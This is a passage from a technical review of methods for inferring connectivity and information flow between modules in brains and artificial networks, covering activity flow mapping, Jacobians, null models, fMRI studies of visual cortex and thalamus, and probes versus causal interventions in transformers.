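More data does not necessarily remove false links. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, simulated networks with known wiring and tried to recover that wiring from activity. Even with unlimited data from every cell, sophisticated methods inferred connections between highly correlated but unconnected neurons.

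Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes a ring of neurons in which each had the same pattern of weights to the others. The researchers scaled all the weights by a single number to move the network from weak to strong recurrence without changing its architecture. With strong recurrence, which can support memory, the network's activity patterns made many unconnected neurons correlate, and methods for inferring connectivity mistook these correlations for connections. The same error may arise in the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues, which store a direction in a ring attractor.

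Das and Fiete trace the problem to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model that the method assumes. If the model were right, the true inputs would account for all the correlation and leave nothing for an unconnected neuron to explain. In the constructed network, adding O to R and S as a source raises the R² for each H unit from 2/3 to 1, because O supplies the product that a linear map cannot form. O thus receives a weight of magnitude ¼ on every H unit, although it sends nothing to H. A model with H's actual function would predict H perfectly from R and S alone.

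Recurrence also creates more indirect paths. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* argues that as recurrence grows stronger, longer chains of connections affect how each pair of neurons varies together. A fitted map compresses all these chains into one weight per pair.

In an artificial network, the analyst can add up indirect paths from the weights instead of inferring them. Let A hold all the weights. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and Aⁿ sums these products over every path of n steps between each pair of units. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, combined path lengths as follows:

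M = Σₙ (αA/ρ)ⁿ, for n from 2 to L + 1

ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A, L is the number of time steps in a trial, and α (set to 0.8) makes longer paths count for less. The sum starts at 2 because the shortest route from input to output passes through one hidden unit.

Sharma and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on each of four tasks. The networks received 16 noisy features in four groups, presented over five time steps. Depending on the task, they had to report each group's mean, or subtract, add or multiply the means of different groups. Sharma and colleagues then correlated the input-to-output part of M with the input-output map of an ideal solution.

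| Task | Multi-step map | Recurrent weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The left column is good evidence that paths through the weights recover the routes on the three linear tasks, but the right column is a weak comparison. Hidden units have no natural order, so hidden unit 3 need not correspond to input 3 or output 3. The recurrent weights could therefore be perfectly modular and still correlate poorly with a matrix of inputs and outputs. The multi-step map sums paths over all the hidden units, so their order doesn't affect it.

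Path length also indicates when an input arrived. An input that arrives two time steps before the response has to take a path of length four: into the hidden units, twice around them, and out. When Sharma and colleagues presented the signal only on alternate time steps, with noise in between, the group structure was clear for even path lengths and largely absent for odd ones.

The score of 0.92 for multiplication does not measure whether the method can find the routes that multiplication uses. Sharma and colleagues defined the ideal map for this task by taking the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs and averaging them over trials. The group means average zero, so every term that involves a product vanishes, leaving only the link from the first group to the first output. In the constructed network, the method cannot find the routes, because the paths from R to O through the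 four H units have strengths of ½, ½, −½ and −½, which sum to zero. M leaves out the function each unit applies to its input, so it misses R's influence on O, just as regression does.

### Skip connections

Transformers and many other deep networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's activity forward unchanged and add the next layer's contribution to it. If hₗ is the running total at layer l, and g is what the next layer computes, then

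hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + g(hₗ)

A map that copies hₗ will predict hₗ₊₁ well if g is small. If g has a tenth of the variance of hₗ and is uncorrelated with it, copying gives an R² of 1 − 0.1/1.1, or about 0.91, without capturing anything that the layer computed. After ten further contributions of that size, all uncorrelated with hₗ and with one another, copying still explains about half of the variance.

Predicting hₗ₊₁ from hₗ reflects a real route, since the skip connection carries hₗ forward. But the prediction would score just as well if the later layer's update, g, were random noise, so a high R² is not evidence that the later layer processes the earlier layer's output. Predicting g(hₗ) instead is more informative. For fits that still target hₗ₊₁, copying hₗ unchanged is a better baseline than predicting the mean.

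### Ruling out false links

Partial regression can correct for a common source. The analyst predicts both the source module and the target module from a set of control modules, subtracts the predictions, and fits a map between the remainders. If D were a noisy copy of r, controlling for R would reduce D's weight on H to its correct value of zero. In the network as designed, D is a perfect copy, so nothing remains of D after controlling for R and the fit cannot determine its weight. Partial regression also requires a recording of the common source and a correct model of its effect. Controlling for R and S does not remove the false link from O to H. The choice between using one source module and using all the other modules at once matters more when the aim is to predict a module's activity as fully as possible.

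Time lags can help determine which way signals travel between modules. Suppose each connection in the constructed network takes one time step, and new values of r and s arrive at every step. R's activity then predicts H's activity one step later, but H's activity does not predict R's next value. The lag also removes the false link from D to H, because both receive r at the same time. If H received r one step later than D, the false link would return. Lags also make no difference if the inputs stay constant throughout a trial. Wu and Pillow suggest choosing the lag that predicts best, which is sensible for estimating a map but does not by itself establish direction. In a network without recurrence, the order of the layers determines which way signals can travel.

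Perturbing the activity is more reliable. If the analyst sets D to a random sign on each trial, independently of r, D no longer correlates with H and its weight falls to zero, while R's stays at ¼. This takes only a few lines of code in an artificial network. In brains it requires a difficult experiment, such as the one in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* (Javadzadeh, 2022), which briefly silenced one area while recording from another. Das and Fiete also suggest injecting strong noise, or pushing the network far from its usual state, to reduce the errors that strong recurrence causes. Medical Xpress quotes their conclusion that, with enough data of this kind, simple correlations could recover the connections much better than sophisticated methods can from ordinary activity.

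### The Jacobian

For small changes, there is no need to estimate a map at all. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the target's activity with respect to the source's, at one particular input:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ

Changing the source by a small amount δ changes the target by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. For a single layer, Jᵢⱼ is the weight from source unit j to target unit i, multiplied by the slope of i's activation function at its current input. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the Jacobian of the whole route. Software for training networks computes these derivatives automatically. Sharma and colleagues note that measuring a biological circuit's Jacobian across the range of natural stimuli would be impractical.

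In the constructed network, the Jacobians from D to H and from H to R are zero on every trial, so both false links disappear. The Jacobian from R to an H unit is ½ or −½ if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, with the slope of max(0, z) at z = 0 taken as 0, as is usual. The Jacobian from R to O is s/2. Its sign depends on the stimulus, and the fitted map missed this dependence.

Averaging the Jacobian over trials would lose this influence again, because s/2 averages to zero. The same kind of averaging removed the product terms from the ideal map for Sharma and colleagues' multiplication task. Averaging the absolute value of s/2, which is ½, keeps the influence but discards its sign.

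The Jacobian is exact only for very small changes. Flipping r from +1 to −1 changes O by twice as much as s/2 would predict, because the flip also switches on an H unit that was off, which the derivative at the starting point does not include. Mohapatra and Bassett measure the effect of a larger change directly by applying fixed shifts to attention heads. The Jacobian also does not account for how much a source normally varies. If the rule never changed, R would convey nothing to H, but its derivatives would be the same. A fitted map would show no connection from R to H in that case, because a source that never varies cannot predict anything.

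## Predicting a module's activity from the other modules

Activity flow mapping uses the fitted maps to measure how much of a module's activity during a task can be predicted from the rest of the network. It requires only recordings of activity, so an analyst can apply it to layers or clusters of units as well as to brain regions.

### The procedure

1. Estimate the connections between modules from one set of data.
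2. Choose a target module and hold out its task activity.
3. Multiply the task activity of every other module by its connection to the target.
4. Add up the products.
5. Compare the sum with the target's real activity, then repeat with another module as the target.

The prediction for module j is

x̂ⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ, for all i ≠ j

where xᵢ is the activity of module i in one task condition and wⱼᵢ is the fitted connection from i to j. In brain studies, xᵢ is often a single number, the average response of a region. Each product wⱼᵢxᵢ is an "activity flow", and comparing the products indicates which sources contributed most to the prediction.

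Another version uses only one source module. If x lists the activities of the source's units and W is the fitted map to the target's units, the prediction is

ŷ = xW

This measures how much of the target's activity one module could account for on its own. In the constructed network, the map from H to O has two connections of +1 and two of −1, and it predicts O perfectly.

Cole and colleagues introduced the method in 2016. In *The explanatory power of activity flow models of brain function*, Cole (2024) says the original study first used ordinary correlations as connections, then found that multiple regression gave better predictions in both simulations and brain data. He also gives a more general formula, x̂ⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ), which is the equation for a unit in an artificial network, except that the weights come from recordings instead of training. In *Cognitive task information is transferred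 between brain regions via resting-state network topology*, Ito, Kulkarni and colleagues (2017) built information transfer mapping on the same idea to test whether predicted activity carries information about the task.

### Scoring the prediction

The usual scores are the Pearson correlation, the mean absolute error and R². The last two penalise errors of scale, but correlation does not, so a prediction that is always a quarter of the true value still has a correlation of 1.

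The map from S to O has the opposite sign under each rule, so a map fitted under rule +1 is wrong on every trial under rule −1, with a correlation of −1 and an R² of −3. Using one set of connections for every task assumes that the routes stay the same, which is false for this network.

It also matters whether the correlation between predicted and real activity is calculated across conditions or across modules. The first tests whether the model predicts when a given module is active, while the second tests whether it predicts which modules are most active in a given condition. The second correlation can be high just because some modules are consistently more active than others. If three modules have activities of 10, 5 and 1 in one task and 10, 5 and 2 in another, their average pattern correlates with each task's pattern at above 0.99, even though it contains no information about how the tasks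 differ.

Even a perfect prediction score does not establish that activity flows into the target module. In the constructed network, the other modules predict each of the five modules perfectly, including R and S, which receive no input from any other module. This is possible because D supplies a copy of r, and a weighted sum of H's units gives s. Cole therefore treats good prediction as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be the true causal one.

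### Why the connections need separate data

Testing on new trials guards against overfitting, but it does not help if the connections already contain the task response. A connection estimated during the task will include any correlation caused by a stimulus driving both modules, and the model then appears to explain a response that the analyst has already built into it. Brain researchers therefore often estimate connections while participants rest in the scanner. *Distributed cortical network dynamics of binocular convergent eye movements in humans* further separated the connection estimates from the task data. For 27 of its 48 participants, it modelled task activity with connections from a second resting scan, taken 1 to 31 days after the first.

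An artificial network has no resting state, but the analyst can instead fit the connections on inputs from other tasks. Those inputs must use the same routes, or the connections may fail as the map from S to O does when the rule changes.

Using separate data also doesn't remove the target's own activity from its sources. For example, adding O as a source makes the prediction of H perfect, but only because O gets the product r·s from H. H's own activity is partly being used to predict it. In a network without recurrence, the analyst can avoid this by using only sources that come before the target. Brain researchers don't have a known order, and their recordings also mix activity from neighbouring tissue.

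### Choosing a fair null

A null model removes one ingredient and keeps the rest, so the appropriate null depends on which ingredient the researcher wants to credit.

Shuffling the connections tests whether it matters which source connects to which target. For the map from H to O, there are six ways to arrange two connections of +1 and two of −1. One is correct, and one gives the opposite answer on every trial. The other four give r, −r, s or −s, none of which correlates with O. The shuffled scores average 0 but range from −1 to 1, so the real score should be compared with their whole distribution, not only the average. With only six arrangements, the p-value for the correct one can't be below 1/6.

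Setting all source activity to the same value tests whether the source pattern matters. Any accuracy that remains must come from the connections, for instance because some targets have stronger connections in total. In the example, the four connections sum to zero, so the prediction for O is always 0.

Replacing each source's activity with its mean over tasks usually gives a null that is harder to beat, because it keeps the real connections and the typical pattern of activity and removes only the differences between tasks. A model has to beat this null before a researcher can claim to have predicted task-specific activity. Here the null also predicts 0 for O, since each H unit has the same average activity, but in the three-module example it would do almost as well as a perfect model.

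### Category selectivity in visual cortex

Some regions of the visual cortex respond more strongly to one kind of image, such as faces, than to others. In *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex*, Cocuzza, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2024) tested whether activity from elsewhere in the cortex could account for this selectivity. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. The data came from 352 people, split into equal discovery and replication groups, who had viewed images of bodies, faces, places and tools during a memory task. The researchers used resting scans to estimate the connections among 360 cortical regions. To limit blurring, they excluded source tissue within 10 mm of the region whose activity they were predicting.

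Across 24 task conditions, the predicted responses of the selective regions in the right hemisphere closely matched the real ones (r = 0.92, R² = 0.80). Cocuzza and colleagues then rescaled the activity to avoid negative values and measured each region's selectivity as its response to its preferred category divided by its average response to the other three. A ratio of 1 means no selectivity.

| Category | Real selectivity | Predicted from the rest of the cortex | Predicted from V1 only | Predicted from V1, then the whole cortex |
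|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Faces | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Places | 2.59 | 1.80 | 1.13 | 1.94 |
| Tools | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

Cocuzza and colleagues estimated the share of selectivity that comes from other regions by dividing predicted selectivity by actual selectivity. The estimates were 81% for bodies, 96% for faces, 69% for places and 97% for tools. All four were significantly above 50%, which the researchers took to mean that activity from other regions was the main cause of the selectivity.

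This measure is too generous, because a prediction with no selectivity has a ratio of 1 rather than 0 and would still score 87% for tools and 73% for faces. Counting only the excess above 1, the model recovers about 89% of the average selectivity for faces and 80% for tools, but only about half for bodies and places. The model clearly predicts some selectivity in every case, but the claim that other regions account for most of it is much less secure for bodies and places.

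For the null models, the researchers gave each group of regions the connections of another selective group instead of shuffling connections at random. This is a stricter test because the substituted connections are plausible for a visual region. The correct connections produced higher selectivity in all 12 comparisons, although the margin was small when the tool regions received the place regions' connections (p = 0.04).

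Circularity was still a concern because resting connections have no direction. A face region might send its selective response to other regions, which the model would then use to predict the face region. Excluding other regions known to respond to the categories barely changed the pattern of results. Cocuzza and colleagues also built a model whose only input was activity in V1, the first cortical area to receive most visual signals. V1 was not selective for any of the four categories, yet the model's predictions were significantly selective for all of them. The predictions also outperformed those from models with permuted connections for bodies, faces and places, but not for tools (p = 0.8), so the tool result does not depend on the particular connections from V1.

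The researchers call direct flow from V1 "sufficient" for selectivity, meaning only that the predicted ratio was reliably above 1. For places it was 1.13, far below the real ratio. Passing the predictions through the rest of the visual system did not consistently raise the ratios. After two further steps, the ratio for faces had fallen to 0.90, meaning that the model predicted a weaker response to faces than to other images. Passing the predictions through the whole cortex raised all four ratios above those from V1 alone.

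Cocuzza and colleagues also cite a simulation from the 2016 study, in which activity flow mapping worked best when regions influenced one another strongly and themselves weakly. They therefore treat accurate prediction as a sign that processing is distributed. The simulation supports this inference for similar networks, but it does not hold in general, because R and S are perfectly predictable even though neither receives input from the other modules.

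### From the thalamus to the cortex

Hwang, Shine and colleagues (2022) used the version with one source in *Thalamocortical contributions to cognitive task activity*. They predicted activity in 400 cortical regions from activity in 2,445 voxels (small volumes) in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain with connections throughout the cortex. Their two datasets covered 21 people performing 24 tasks and a rest condition, and six people performing 103 tasks. They split each dataset in half, built the model from one half, and compared its predictions with cortical activity in the other.

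The average correlation between predicted and real cortical patterns was 0.29 in the larger group and 0.15 in the smaller. Noisy recordings limit how high these scores can go, so Hwang and colleagues divided them by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score given how reliably the predicted and real patterns repeat between halves of the data. The adjusted scores were 0.50 for the larger group and 0.62 for the smaller, whose less reliable data gave it a lower noise ceiling.

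In the published peer reviews of Hwang and colleagues' paper, reviewers objected that the null models appeared weak, that it was no surprise the thalamus outperformed them, and that the raw correlations were not impressive. The researchers responded by adding the noise ceiling and the mean-over-tasks null to their existing nulls, which shuffled the thalamic activity or made it uniform.

In the larger group, the model outperformed all three nulls. In the smaller group, it outperformed the shuffled and uniform nulls but not the new one, the mean over tasks (p = 0.17). A test with six people could easily miss a real difference, but there is no good evidence in that group that the model predicts differences between tasks. The headline claim that the thalamus accounts for up to 38% of the variance in cortical patterns comes from this same group, as the square of 0.62. The corresponding figure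 for the larger group is 25%.

The reviewers also objected that the connections came from the same scans as the task activity. Hwang and colleagues had used regression to remove the task response before estimating the connections, but the reviewers worried that some of it remained. They suggested taking the connections from independent data, or using each dataset's connections to predict activity in the other. Hwang and colleagues instead checked the cleaned recordings and found that their average correlations with the modelled task response were around 10⁻¹⁰.

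This check offers only weak reassurance, because regression residuals are uncorrelated with the predictors almost by construction. The result would be similar even if the real response had a different shape from the modelled one and much of it remained in the residuals. Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem either, because both halves contain the same tasks. Exchanging connections between the datasets would have been a better test.

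Hwang and colleagues also compared the thalamus with other sources, including the hippocampus and 100 cortical regions of similar size. The thalamus gave the best predictions after they adjusted for noise. They acknowledge that the model cannot establish the direction of influence, so the cortex may be driving the thalamus as well as the reverse.

### Predicting a response through an intermediate module

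So far, each prediction has gone directly from recorded activity to the target. A model can also pass its predictions through an intermediate module, but if every step is linear, it may lose the information that the target's response depends on.

In the constructed network, the best linear map from R and S predicts the following activity in H when r and s are both +1:

| H unit | Real activity | Linear prediction | After subtracting ½ and removing negatives |
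|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| (+, −) | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| (−, +) | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| (−, −) | 0 | −¼ | 0 |

O receives ¾ − ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0 from the linear prediction, so the response is lost, even though the map explains two thirds of the variance in H. The same happens for the other three combinations of r and s.

Subtracting ½ and replacing negative values with zero leaves only the correct unit active, at ¼. O is then ¼, which has the right sign but is too small. Over all four combinations, the predicted response correlates perfectly with the real one, but its mean absolute error is ¾ and its R² is only about 0.44. The exact threshold is not critical. Replacing negative values with zero without subtracting anything also gives ¼, and subtracting ¼ first gives ½, the largest value any threshold can give.

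Ito, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing neural network models from brain data reveals representational transformations*, built a model of this kind from the fMRI data of 96 people. Participants followed combinations of three rules, drawn from a set of 12, which told them how to respond to pairs of sights and sounds by pressing one of four buttons. There were 64 combinations. The model added the activity that rules and stimuli would produce in a set of intermediate regions, removed negative values, and passed the result on to the motor cortex:

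X_output = max(0, X_rule W₁ + X_stimulus W₂) W₃

All three sets of connections came from resting scans. No training on the task adjusted them.

Ito and colleagues called the intermediate regions "conjunction hubs", because they were supposed to combine rules with stimuli as H does. To find them in the brain, they first trained an artificial network on an equivalent task until it was over 99.5% accurate. They then switched on each of its 28 inputs separately, 12 for rules and 16 for pairs of stimuli, and recorded the activity of its second hidden layer. They correlated these activity patterns to make a table of how similarly the layer represented each pair of inputs. They made the same table for each of 360 brain regions and chose the 10 regions whose tables most resembled the network's. They used the artificial network only to choose the regions, and used none of its weights in the brain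 model.

To test the model, the researchers simulated 960 trials per person and averaged the predicted motor activity for each of the four responses. They trained a classifier on these predictions from 72 people, then used it to identify the real responses of the other 24 from their motor activity. The classifier chose between two fingers on each hand, so chance was 50%.

| Model | Right hand | Left hand |
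|---|---|---|
| Full model | 62.7% | 77.6% |
| Hubs removed, connections refitted | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Negative values kept | 50.7% | 45.7% |
| Rule connections set to zero | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Random regions as hubs (average) | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Shuffled connections (average) | 51.2% | 50.8% |

The full model beat chance for both hands, so resting connections and a simple threshold can carry enough information to separate the responses. The evidence for the particular hubs is weaker than it appears in the table. Each response followed the same balanced mixture of rules and stimuli, so averaging over trials made the inputs identical for every response. Any linear model must therefore predict the same motor activity for both fingers. Removing the hubs or keeping the negative values makes the model linear, so it must fail wherever the real hubs are. It must also fail without the rules, because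 the stimuli alone are balanced across responses. These controls confirm that the task requires a nonlinear combination of rules and stimuli, as the constructed network does, but they cannot show that the 10 chosen regions perform it.

The random regions and shuffled connections are more relevant comparisons, because those models could have succeeded. The chosen hubs did better than 96.4% of random sets for the left hand but only 83.3% for the right. The real connections did better than 97.0% of shuffled ones for the left hand and 86.4% for the right. Individual shuffles varied widely, as did the six arrangements of the map from H to O, with some shuffles performing well above chance and others well below.

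The results also depended on the number of hubs. The 20 regions most similar to the artificial network worked about as well as the top 10. With 30, accuracy for the left hand fell to 43.5%, and with 40, accuracy was not above chance for either hand. Ito and colleagues suggest that the additional regions contributed irrelevant activity. This is plausible and fits the idea that resemblance to the artificial network helps to locate useful regions, but other sets of regions may work just as well.

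### Simulated lesions

A simulated lesion removes a source from the sum by setting its activity or its connections to zero, in order to measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Removing the source subtracts its contribution, wⱼᵢxᵢ, from the prediction. Every other source keeps the activity it had in the intact network.

A real lesion would also change the other modules, so the simulation tests how much the fitted model relies on a source. The network may rely on that source much more or much less. Suppose ridge regression with a very small penalty predicts H from R, S and D, splitting the credit for r equally between R and D. Removing either from the sum lowers the R² for each H unit from about 0.67 to about 0.58, so the two seem equally important. In the network, setting R to zero leaves O at zero on every trial, while setting D to zero has no effect on H or O.

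The opposite error can also occur. If the model predicts O from all the other modules and gives its weight to H, removing R does not change its prediction, because H's recorded activity still contains the effect of r. If the model instead predicted H from R, and then O from the predicted H, removing R would change the prediction for O, provided that the model included a suitable threshold.

Refitting the connections after removing R lets D take over R's share of the prediction, so the score for H doesn't fall. Refitting therefore tests whether a source has information that the others lack. Without refitting, the lesion measures how the original fit divided the prediction among the sources. Ito and colleagues refitted the connections when they removed the hubs but not when they removed the rules, so the two lesions are not directly comparable.

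Hwang and colleagues used simulated lesions to test whether some parts of the thalamus mattered more than others. They ranked voxels by how strongly they took part in the main patterns of activity across tasks, set the activity of 20% of them to zero at a time, and repeated the prediction. In both datasets, removing higher-ranked voxels reduced accuracy more. The researchers then compared these results with real damage in 20 stroke patients, 12 of whom had impairments in several areas of cognition. In the dataset with 103 tasks, the simulated lesions had larger effects at the sites of damage in those 12 patients than in the other eight. In the dataset with more participants, the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.065).

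## Checking predicted activity against decodable task information

A prediction can match nearly all of a module's activity and still lose the task variable. If the variable accounts for 1% of the module's variance, a map that reproduces everything else and drops the variable has an R² of 0.99. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found variables like this in trained speech models by comparing probes that decode a feature from a layer's activity with probes that reconstruct the activity from a set of features. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, phonetic information was decodable, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. A model tuned to transcribe speech gave the same result for the speaker's identity. The analyst therefore has to test whether the task variable can be decoded from the predicted activity.

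### Testing in the target's own code

The analyst fits a classifier to the target module's real activity and then applies it, unchanged, to the activity predicted from a source. Fitting a new classifier to the predictions would be too lenient, because it could decode information from patterns that don't encode that information in the target. Suppose a faulty map from D to H sets the units (+, +) and (−, +) to ½ when the rule r is +1, and the other two to ½ when r is −1. A new classifier would decode r perfectly from these predictions. But these patterns encode the stimulus in H's real activity, so a rule classifier fitted to that activity performs at chance on the predictions, and a stimulus classifier outputs the value of r.

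With the correct least-squares maps, classifiers fitted to H's real activity have the following accuracy on predicted activity:

| Source of the predicted activity | R² for H | Rule r | Stimulus s | Response r·s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and S | 2/3 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| R | 1/3 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 1/3 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| O | 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The activity predicted from R and S has the highest R², and both inputs can be decoded from it, but the linear map loses the response. An analyst who checked only R² and the rule would conclude that the map had captured what H does.

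The row for D shows a false transfer, because D sends nothing to H. D's predictions are identical to R's, so no test on the predicted activity can distinguish the two. The row for O has the direction wrong, because O gets the response from H. A successful test shows that the source's activity could supply the variable in the target's code, but not that the target gets the variable from the source. Randomising D's activity while fitting the map removes the false transfer, just as it removed the false link.

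### Information transfer mapping

Ito and colleagues (2017) developed this kind of test for pairs of brain regions. They contrast it with ordinary decoding, which shows that an experimenter can read the information but not that any other part of the brain can. Their 32 participants performed 64 tasks, each combining one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules. Each task appeared in two blocks of three trials. The researchers estimated the connections from a 14-minute resting scan taken before the tasks.

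The method predicts the target's pattern in block k from the source's pattern and then compares it with the target's average pattern under each rule:

B̂ₖ = AₖW

transfer = average over k of [z(B̂ₖ, same rule) − mean z(B̂ₖ, other rules)]

Aₖ is the source's activity pattern, W is the fitted map, and z is a rank correlation after a transformation that stretches values near 1 and −1. The average patterns come from the target's real activity in other blocks. Subtracting the correlations with the wrong rules removes whatever the prediction shares with all the rules, so a general response to doing a task cannot raise the score. Ito and colleagues tested every ordered pair among 360 regions and corrected for the number of tests.

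Without the transformation, H's real activity in the constructed network scores 1.15 for the rule, while activity predicted from D scores 2, the maximum. The predicted activity contains only the rule, but the real activity also varies with the stimulus, which lowers its correlation with the average pattern for the rule. A high transfer score can therefore mean that the map has removed other information, so the size of the score is a poor guide to the strength of a route.

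In the brain data, the scores were much smaller:

| Rule type | Information in the regions themselves | Transfer between regions | Networks mainly involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.02 | 0.02 | frontoparietal |
| Sensory | 0.02 | 0.01 | dorsal attention, visual |
| Motor | 0.06 | 0.09 | somatomotor |

A transfer of 0.02 means that a predicted pattern correlated at most about 0.02 more strongly with the right rule's pattern than with the others. These averages include only the significant results, so they overstate the typical effect. There is evidence that the mapping preserves some rule information, and shuffling the connections between whole networks confirmed that this depends on which source connects to which target.

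Ito and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated network of 250 regions in five groups. One group was a hub, whose regions each had a 20% chance of a connection with any given region outside the group, compared with 5% for the other groups. They simulated four tasks by stimulating a different set of hub regions for each. Transfers between the hub and the other groups averaged 0.13, while those among the other groups averaged −0.0002. This is encouraging because the hub drove all the other groups, which could have produced false transfers between them. But the method also found transfers into the hub, where all the task information had started. These may be real, since the other groups do send connections back, but they confirm that a transfer score does not show where information originated.

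The claim about hubs in the brain draws on both the information transfers and the resting connections. The frontoparietal, cingulo-opercular and dorsal attention networks, which are associated with cognitive control, had the strongest average connections to regions outside their own network. Under the strict correction for multiple tests, regions in the frontoparietal network transferred information for two of the three rule types. Under a more lenient correction, the frontoparietal, dorsal attention and default mode networks each transferred information for all three. No single region transferred all three types under either correction. Ito and colleagues conclude that the frontoparietal regions act collectively as a flexible hub, so an analyst would find this hub only by treating the whole network as one module.

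The counting rule favours large networks, since a network counts as transferring a rule type if any of its regions does. The lenient result also fits the theory imperfectly, because it omits one of the three control networks, the cingulo-opercular network, and includes the default mode network, which is not among them. Even a network that transfers every rule type may only pass the rules on without coordinating anything.

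Ito and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only linear transfer, so it measures communication better than computation. A later study, *Network modeling of dynamic brain interactions predicts emergence of neural information*, added timing by combining activity flow models with moment-by-moment decoding of sensory and response information from EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp.

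### Predicting regions that encode context

A region may encode a variable and have activity that is easy to predict without the predicted activity carrying that variable. This distinction affects how to interpret *The thalamus encodes and updates context representations during hierarchical cognitive control* (Chen, Leach and colleagues, 2024). Its 59 participants saw a cue and then judged either whether a picture showed a face or whether it showed a scene. The cue's texture, which the researchers call the context, determined whether its shape or its colour indicated which judgement to make. For some participants, a solid cue meant using shape and a hollow cue meant using colour, while for others this was reversed.

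Chen and colleagues first located the cortical regions whose activity patterns differed with the context, the relevant feature or the decision. They then used activity flow mapping to predict each region's activity from thalamic activity. After adjustment for noise, the correlation between predicted and real patterns averaged 0.36 in context regions, 0.26 in decision regions, 0.20 in regions for the relevant colour and 0.19 in regions for the relevant shape. The predictions outperformed two null models, one with shuffled thalamic activity and one with shuffled connections.

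The researchers conclude that the thalamus helps to encode and update context in the cortex. But when they compared regions, they combined trials from both contexts into a single response pattern, which removes any difference between the contexts. The score of 0.36 therefore measures how well the thalamus predicts average activity in regions that happen to encode context. These regions may also score higher because their recordings are cleaner, since the noise adjustment used the reliability of the predictions but not of the cortical recordings. Classifiers that read the context from the thalamus itself provide more direct evidence, but their accuracy was at most about 52%, with chance at 50%.

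Comparisons with other sources give limited support to a special role for the thalamus. Thalamic activity predicted activity in decision regions better than activity in any part of the basal ganglia did. For context regions, it outperformed the putamen and the globus pallidus, but Chen and colleagues do not report an advantage over the caudate nucleus. A transfer test would be more informative. It would fit a context classifier to the region's real activity, then apply it to the cortical patterns predicted separately for solid and hollow cues.

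### Decodable and used

A successful transfer also does not show whether the network uses the information. Information can be decodable or not, and used or not, and all four combinations occur in the constructed network.

| | The response depends on it | The response does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can read it | r·s in H | r in D |
| A linear classifier cannot fully read it | r·s in R and S together | r·s in D |

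The categories apply to a variable in a module, not to the whole module. For example, the response depends on r·s in H but not on r in H.

There is good evidence that probes can read information in trained networks that the networks barely use at that point. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth (the number of open brackets) correlated with the true values at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy over long distances by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4.

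Further interventions indicated that the network does use depth, because the directions for depth and for distance within the nesting help determine which tokens the attention head attends to. An experiment that removes information at one point in the network can therefore miss its use elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also caution that their tasks depend on retrieving a single token, which may favour a sparse route, and that the gap could be smaller in tasks that combine several variables.

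Something similar happens in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of features, with only a few active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Ablating features from both lists changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

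Part of this difference arises because the researchers selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The more useful finding is that the probe's own top features had little effect on the answer, though more than random features did.

Errors appear to offer a simpler test. If a probe can read the right answer on trials where the model gives a wrong one, the model seems to have the information and not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, in which a probe on the final layer found the right answer on 73.9% of error trials, 37 times the chance rate. The model may still have used the information, however. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose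 the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model's scores for the two answers are

S = (0, Z − 2)

The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. But that score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the right answer can still be decoded from the scores. To find out whether information is lost between the final layer and the scores, the analyst has to compare probes on the two, using the same trials.

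There is less evidence for the opposite case, in which a network uses information that a linear probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten objects. The model represents each patch of an image as a token and uses an extra classification token to produce its answer. The researchers used activation patching, which copies a token's activity from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying an object's token from an image with two objects into one with a single object changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such tokens only weakly. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the classification token were already over 90% accurate in the middle layers, but copying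 it changed the answer only in the final layers.

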